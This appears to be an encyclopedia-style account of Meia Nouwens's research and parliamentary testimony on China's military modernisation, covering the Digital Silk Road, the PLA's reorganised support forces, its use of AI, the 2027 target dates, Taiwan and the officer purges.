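In *China’s Digital Silk Road* (2021), Nouwens, Lons and colleagues examined how other countries' use of Chinese digital equipment affects Western arms companies, which few others had studied. If a country runs its government networks on Chinese equipment and orders a Western fighter jet, the manufacturer has to send it software and maintenance data, and the country's allies may want to share intelligence with its air force. The manufacturer and the allies each have to judge whether the data could leak, and whether safeguards would reduce the risk enough for the sale to go ahead.

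The main result of the research is *The Digital Silk Road*, a book published in the IISS's Adelphi series in 2022. It brings together work by eight specialists. Nouwens wrote the introduction and conclusion with David Gordon, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department. She also wrote the chapter on identifying the Digital Silk Road, which was difficult because the label covers a loose collection of commercial and diplomatic activities.

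The contributors worried mainly that the Chinese government could use Chinese companies to "rewire" the world's digital systems, from cables to code, and to spread its idea of cyber sovereignty, under which each state controls its own part of the internet. They were less worried about the companies becoming competitive. But Gordon and colleagues also saw a limit to the government's influence, because the more it intervenes, the more its companies look like instruments of the state and the more resistance they meet abroad.

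This complicates the 2018 report, in which Nouwens and Legarda treated state direction as China's great advantage. Both views can be right, but a government that pushes companies into military work at home can damage their reputation overseas, a drawback of fusion that the 2018 report largely left out. The resistance doesn't seem to have settled the contest, though. In October 2025 CNAS, a Washington think tank, published case studies of Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia and was still asking how the United States and its allies could offer a better alternative.

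Besides their NATO report, Nouwens and Legarda published *Guardians of the Belt and Road* (2018), about the Chinese private security companies that protect projects and workers overseas.

### The end of the Strategic Support Force

The Strategic Support Force, the PLA's space and cyber branch, was central to Nouwens and Legarda's 2018 account of fusion. The branch had signed agreements with universities and software companies, and its deputy commander had moved to the department that buys the PLA's equipment. Nouwens and Legarda asked whether China would become more open about how the branch shared cyber work with the Ministry of State Security. That question became outdated on 19 April 2024, when Xi dissolved the branch.

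Three new arms took over its work: the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force. Wuthnow (2025), of the US National Defense University, writes that the Information Support Force is responsible for defending networks and supporting communications. Nouwens analysed it in *China's new Information Support Force*, which the IISS published on 3 May 2024, two weeks after the announcement. She wrote that the three arms share the same grade, below the regular services and the theatre commands, which run operations in each region. The arms still report directly to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA and that Xi chairs.

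Xi's reasons for breaking up a branch less than ten years old are still unclear. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force* suggests corruption scandals, bureaucratic infighting, a wish for better operational performance, or all three. The new arrangement at least fits the PLA's plans for AI. Software that helps a commander direct ships, aircraft and missiles together needs data from all of them, over a network that keeps working during an attack. In *The Future of China's New Information Support Force*, Singer and Graham (2025) say the force's tasks include building such a network and promoting new technology such as AI.

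### Nouwens on military AI

Nouwens's main recent work on the subject is *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, an October 2025 chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. China had hoped to overtake the West in AI that year. Nouwens writes that the PLA has made AI a priority because it has so many possible applications, but that no one can accurately establish how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces because systematic information is lacking.

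Her judgement is more careful than the 2018 report's statement that AI "will be incorporated" into weapons of all kinds. The chapter's subtitle also suggests a change of emphasis, from AI in single weapons towards a "battle brain". The two-seat J-20S stealth fighter shows how the two can be combined. According to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, the plan is for AI to help the second pilot process information and control several drones during combat. This is a concept for using the aircraft, and outsiders can't tell from it how many crews can do this.

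Civilian data may narrow the gap a little. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recommends using data from China's civilian drone companies and research institutes as a guide to the military's future technology. This approach resembles Nouwens's work on arms revenue and has a similar weakness, because a company's products show what the PLA could buy but not what its units have received or learned to use.

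The 2018 report's discussion of risk is mainly about Europe losing its technological lead and the effect on the balance of power. The rules it proposes cover investment, exports and research. Nouwens and Legarda noted that China wanted to shape international norms for AI, and that its 2017 Cybersecurity Law restrained companies much more than the government, which was adding AI to its facial-recognition systems. They predicted robots that would "think independently" in battle, but did not discuss accidents or whether a person should have to approve an attack. The main argument of Nouwens's 2025 chapter is also about what the PLA is doing with AI and how well outsiders can measure it.

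Human control of AI has since become an issue in China's own military debate. The PLA's newspaper has promised for years that AI won't replace commanders. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim doubts that the PLA can keep that promise. A commander who has a "battle brain" and only minutes to decide may have little choice but to accept the computer's recommendation.

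Some Chinese military researchers also fear that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. Nouwens and Legarda had listed early warning among the PLA's own uses for AI. If China comes to doubt that its missiles would survive a first strike, it will have more reason to rely on such systems and to launch quickly when they raise an alarm, even though the alarm might be false.

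## Advice to parliaments and public judgements on the PLA

Nouwens testified before the USCC in Washington on 26 January 2023 about technology transfer, focusing on the technology China acquires abroad. Her written statement and her answers to the commissioners are in the USCC's *Hearing on China's Military Diplomacy and Overseas Security Activities* (2023). She shared the last panel with April Herlevi of the Center for Naval Analyses, who spoke about China's arms sales abroad.

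### Testimony on technology transfer

Nouwens told the commissioners that China no longer needed foreign technology for most of its weapons, and that some of its air-to-air missiles had no Western equivalent. China still relied on imports in a few important areas. Engines for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles made up almost half of China's arms imports in SIPRI's data. China produced only 15.3% of the semiconductors it needed, and bought much of its chip-making machinery from the United States and countries friendly to it.

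She paid more attention to how China acquires technology than to the list of gaps. She cited a survey of 160 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2021. About three-quarters dated from 2010 or later, though she allowed that the rise might partly reflect better reporting. She also cited research by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who argue that the more complex weapons become, the harder it is to make use of stolen designs.

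Many of the other routes are legal. Chinese investment in Europe peaked in 2016, the year of the Kuka takeover, and then declined, but Chinese venture capital for European start-ups more than doubled in 2021, to €1.2 billion. In Nouwens's view, Chinese money moved to Europe when the United States tightened its screening of foreign investors, then into smaller deals when European governments began to examine large takeovers. Smaller deals often fall below the screening thresholds. She expected South-East Asia and the Gulf to attract more Chinese investment.

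The figures fit this explanation but would also fit others. Start-up funding boomed almost everywhere in 2021, and much of the Chinese money went into e-commerce, financial technology and gaming, which have little to do with weapons.

Nouwens also counted more than 200 Chinese talent recruitment programmes, which attracted close to 60,000 professionals from overseas between 2008 and 2016. She cited an investigation by the Dutch platform Follow the Money, which found 2,994 papers that European researchers had written with institutes linked to the PLA. About three-quarters involved the National University of Defence Technology. The PLA had also reportedly hired around 30 retired Royal Air Force pilots to train its own pilots.

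She made six recommendations to the US government:

- investigate technology transfer publicly across all industries, including start-ups
- coordinate new restrictions with allies and other partners, since investors go where the rules are weakest
- help universities in partner countries deal with talent recruitment
- keep academic collaboration with China, but define which fields are closed to it
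- offer universities and start-ups other money if they have to turn down Chinese funding
- help countries beyond Europe set up investment screening, and work with the EU on screening investment that flows out to China

The commissioners concentrated on the fourth. Alex Wong asked whether she meant that some research should be off limits. She said yes, and that governments should draw up and update a list of such research because academics didn't know what counted as strategic.

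Aaron Friedberg then argued that nobody yet knows all the military uses of AI or quantum computing, so a government that wants to protect its lead may have to restrict basic research as well. Nouwens doubted that this would work, because scientists publish basic research anyway, but she conceded that her objection did not apply to the skills people gain by doing the research.

That concession weakens her answer, because much of her testimony was about China's interest in skilled people. She said Alibaba bought a German data-analysis start-up partly for its staff. Reading a paper doesn't give anyone the know-how that comes from years in a laboratory. Governments would have to either include some basic research in a list of closed fields or accept that some skills will reach China.

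Little of her advice appears in the recommendations that followed. The USCC drew on the hearing for *China's Relations with Foreign Militaries* (2023), a chapter of its annual report. There it recommends that Congress obtain a briefing on China's training of foreign soldiers and a report on what the PLA learns about American forces through US allies. Neither is among her six recommendations, although the second would cover cases like that of the British pilots. In another chapter closer to her subject, *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), the USCC judges that China already leads in several military technologies, a somewhat bolder claim than hers.

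### Reading the target dates

Two years earlier Nouwens had been involved in a dispute about a single sentence in a party communiqué. The Central Committee issued the communiqué on 29 October 2020, at the end of its Fifth Plenum, and the sentence mentioned 2027, the PLA's centenary. The South China Morning Post's *China vows to build 'fully modern army' by 2027* presented this as a new goal. The party had previously aimed to modernise its forces by 2035, so the deadline seemed to have been brought forward by eight years.

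Nouwens called this a misreading in an article for the Lowy Institute, *Is China speeding up military modernisation? It may, but not yet*. The communiqué does call for faster modernisation, but that passage has no new date, and the party had made similar calls many times before. The 2027 date belongs to a separate goal of "army-building", a broad term that covers loyalty to the party, training, technology and preparation for war. She then compared the communiqué with Xi's speech to the 2017 party congress and the 2019 defence white paper. Together they give three dates:

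- 2027: reach the army-building goal for the centenary
- 2035: "basically complete" the modernisation of the armed forces
- mid-century: have a "world-class" military

Nothing in the official documents suggested that the party had dropped the second date. Nouwens did not rule out that it might do so later, because tension with the United States, Taiwan and India gave the party reasons to hurry.

She looks for what has changed from earlier texts and ignores stock phrases. This method works well for finding out what the party has announced, but it can't reveal what Xi has told his generals in private. A military can also prepare for a war by 2027 without being fully modern by then.

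Alessio Patalano of King's College London made a related point to a House of Commons committee in June 2022. He said that by 2027 the PLA has to be able to act on China's territorial claims, including Taiwan, if the party orders it to, but he distinguished this from any decision to attack. His point is compatible with Nouwens's, but a reader who took only hers about modernisation could underrate the importance of the 2027 date.

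Most later analysis has followed her distinction. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* treats 2027 as a transitional milestone, although two of the analysts it cites see it as the point when a campaign against Taiwan becomes possible. The idea of a deadline has been more persistent in Washington. The Lowy Institute's *China, Taiwan, and the PLA's 2027 milestones* describes an American security establishment that seemed fixated on 2027 as Xi's date for using force.

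### Equipment and the people who use it

Nouwens has twice given evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee. She appeared with Patalano and with Charles Parton of RUSI on 23 February 2021, in the session *China's Military Ambitions* (2021), when the committee was preparing an inquiry into the Indo-Pacific. She returned alone on 7 June 2022 for the inquiry itself, *UK Defence and the Indo-Pacific* (2022), shortly before the committee members left for Australia.

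Her main argument was the same both times: the PLA's equipment has improved much faster than its ability to fight with it. In 2021 she recalled asking PLA officers what their biggest challenge was. They were comfortable with the kit and worried about the people. Chinese military media had a name for part of the problem, the "Five Incapables". Some commanders, according to this criticism, could not:

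- judge a situation
- understand what their superiors intended
- make operational decisions
- deploy forces
- deal with the unexpected

The PLA was trying to fix this by making its exercises less scripted and using more live fire. Nouwens thought exercises could help only to a limited extent in a system whose services had worked separately for so long. In 2022 she pointed out that all five theatre commanders still came from the ground forces, even though the reforms were meant to give the navy and air force more weight. By Xi's own account, progress on linking the forces through information networks was also far behind schedule. The PLA had not fought a war since its border conflict with Vietnam in 1979.

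Most of this evidence comes from the PLA itself. Its officers know their units better than outsiders do, but party leaders also publicise failings to push through reforms, so the criticism may be exaggerated. It also goes out of date. Stuart Anderson, a member of the committee, worried in 2022 that the West had overestimated Russia and would now underestimate China. In reply, Nouwens recommended studying doctrine, training and command as closely as equipment. That is sensible advice, though outsiders find all three harder to observe than a new ship.

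In 2021 she told the committee that China had a global military presence but couldn't sustain operations far from home, and that none of its theatre commands was responsible for expeditions overseas. But it was learning, and on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden its navy had picked up communication protocols and code words based on NATO's.

She estimated that China's long-range nuclear missile forces, on land and at sea, had grown by roughly half since 2017. She saw no change in China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But she thought some new missiles, including the DF-26, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, made the policy harder to interpret.

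She spoke to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly and at Oxford between the two sessions. The Oxford talk, in February 2022, was on the same subject as her evidence that June, so she probably made similar arguments in both.

More recent assessments identify the same gaps as Nouwens but give China more credit for its technology. Sam Roggeveen, who directs the Lowy Institute's International Security Program, still sees weaknesses in aircraft engines, nuclear-powered submarines and anti-submarine warfare. But he also argues that China has stopped imitating others and become a leader in military technology. Nouwens had said something similar only about particular weapons, such as air-to-air missiles. It remains unclear whether the troops can use all this technology. Sharda (2026), in *China's military modernisation*, still asks whether the force produced by the last five-year plan can fight and win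 at the required level of sophistication.

### Taiwan

In February 2021 Nouwens told the Defence Committee that the PLA was not ready to take Taiwan by force. It had to assume that the United States would intervene, and it didn't yet consider itself the equal of the American military. She also thought China's other methods were failing, because economic, diplomatic and military pressure all seemed to put Taiwanese voters off unification. Military pressure was growing anyway. She had counted 44 Chinese air incursions in less than two months and worried that one could lead to a miscalculation.

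The other witnesses agreed that an invasion was not imminent. Parton doubted that China would invade in the 2020s, if ever, even if it had the means, because sanctions could cause unemployment and unrest that would threaten the party. Patalano thought a small target was more likely, especially Pratas, a remote island that Taiwan controls and would struggle to defend.

In June 2022 Nouwens said the PLA was clearly stronger than Taiwan's forces alone because of its size, and better prepared for a war over Taiwan than for any other. It was practising with civilian ferries that could carry troops and vehicles across the strait. She said it was also preparing for the worst case, in which it would fight the United States as well, but Chinese military writers questioned whether it could win such a war. She expected China to fight alone, because China and Russia didn't trust each other enough to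 take such risks for one another.

Her judgement therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese leaders expect the United States to intervene. If they had believed it would stay out, they might have considered the PLA strong enough already in 2022. In that case, a change in American policy would matter more than better joint operations. Both of her assessments are more than four years old, and the PLA has continued to train and buy equipment since then.

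### Loyalty and the purges

In 2021 Nouwens also described a conflict between the initiative and the loyalty the party wants from its officers. Modern war requires commanders who can make quick decisions without waiting for orders, and the party was experimenting with giving lower ranks more responsibility. But it feared that a more professional PLA would become the state's army rather than the party's. She saw this as one reason for Xi's constant calls for loyalty. In 2022 she named trust in the forces and their command structure as a big obstacle.

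She made this argument before the purges that have since removed many senior officers, and it helps explain why the purges could weaken the PLA. An officer who has watched several superiors disappear has good reason to avoid taking the initiative. But the purges might also bring in more capable people, if corruption was what held the old commanders back.

ASPI's *The PLA Modernised but still untrusted* (2025) makes much the same diagnosis in its title. So far the purges don't seem to have changed the official goals. In *Continuity and a Military Purge at China's Fourth Communist Party Plenum*, Cheung (2025) read that October's communiqué much as Nouwens had read the 2020 one, and expected the next five-year plan to keep defence modernisation on its existing course.

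In November 2026, Nouwens and Béraud-Sudreau forecast that the arms industry would recover from the purges. This is her most recent judgement on them, and it covers only that industry. A factory can recover once it has new managers and its contracts resume, but trust between commanders and the party may take longer to rebuild.

### Europe's interests in Asia

Nouwens told the Defence Committee in June 2022, less than four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, that Britain should put Europe's security first for now but stay engaged in Asia in the longer term. She wanted Britain to trade and cooperate with China where it could and to disagree openly over international law, without letting either the cooperation or the disagreement override the other.

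The committee asked what Britain had achieved by sending an aircraft carrier and its escorts to Asia in 2021. Nouwens said the PLA had kept its distance and behaved professionally. She thought Beijing was probably more concerned about Dutch and American participation than about the British ships, because it suggested that European countries might become more involved in the region. She said an annual deployment would make Britain's commitment more believable, but she didn't expect outside navies to reverse China's gains in the South China Sea.

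She also differed from Parton over whom Britain should work with. In 2021 he called for liberal democracies to stand together in a "values war". Nouwens wanted Britain to work with a wider range of governments, including some that don't share all of its values. A developing country that needs a port or a phone network will buy it from China if nobody else offers one. Her position is consistent with her Digital Silk Road research and with her later advice to the USCC to look beyond the usual allies. She acknowledged that some of these partnerships would be difficult decisions.

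China is competing for influence with the same governments. Nouwens told the USCC that Xi had directed the military to take a more active part in foreign policy, which the foreign ministry had largely handled alone. The USCC's chapter on foreign militaries lists the Shangri-La Dialogue among the meetings where Chinese officials can address several countries at once. Nouwens discussed the 2024 Dialogue as a guest on the ChinaPower podcast.
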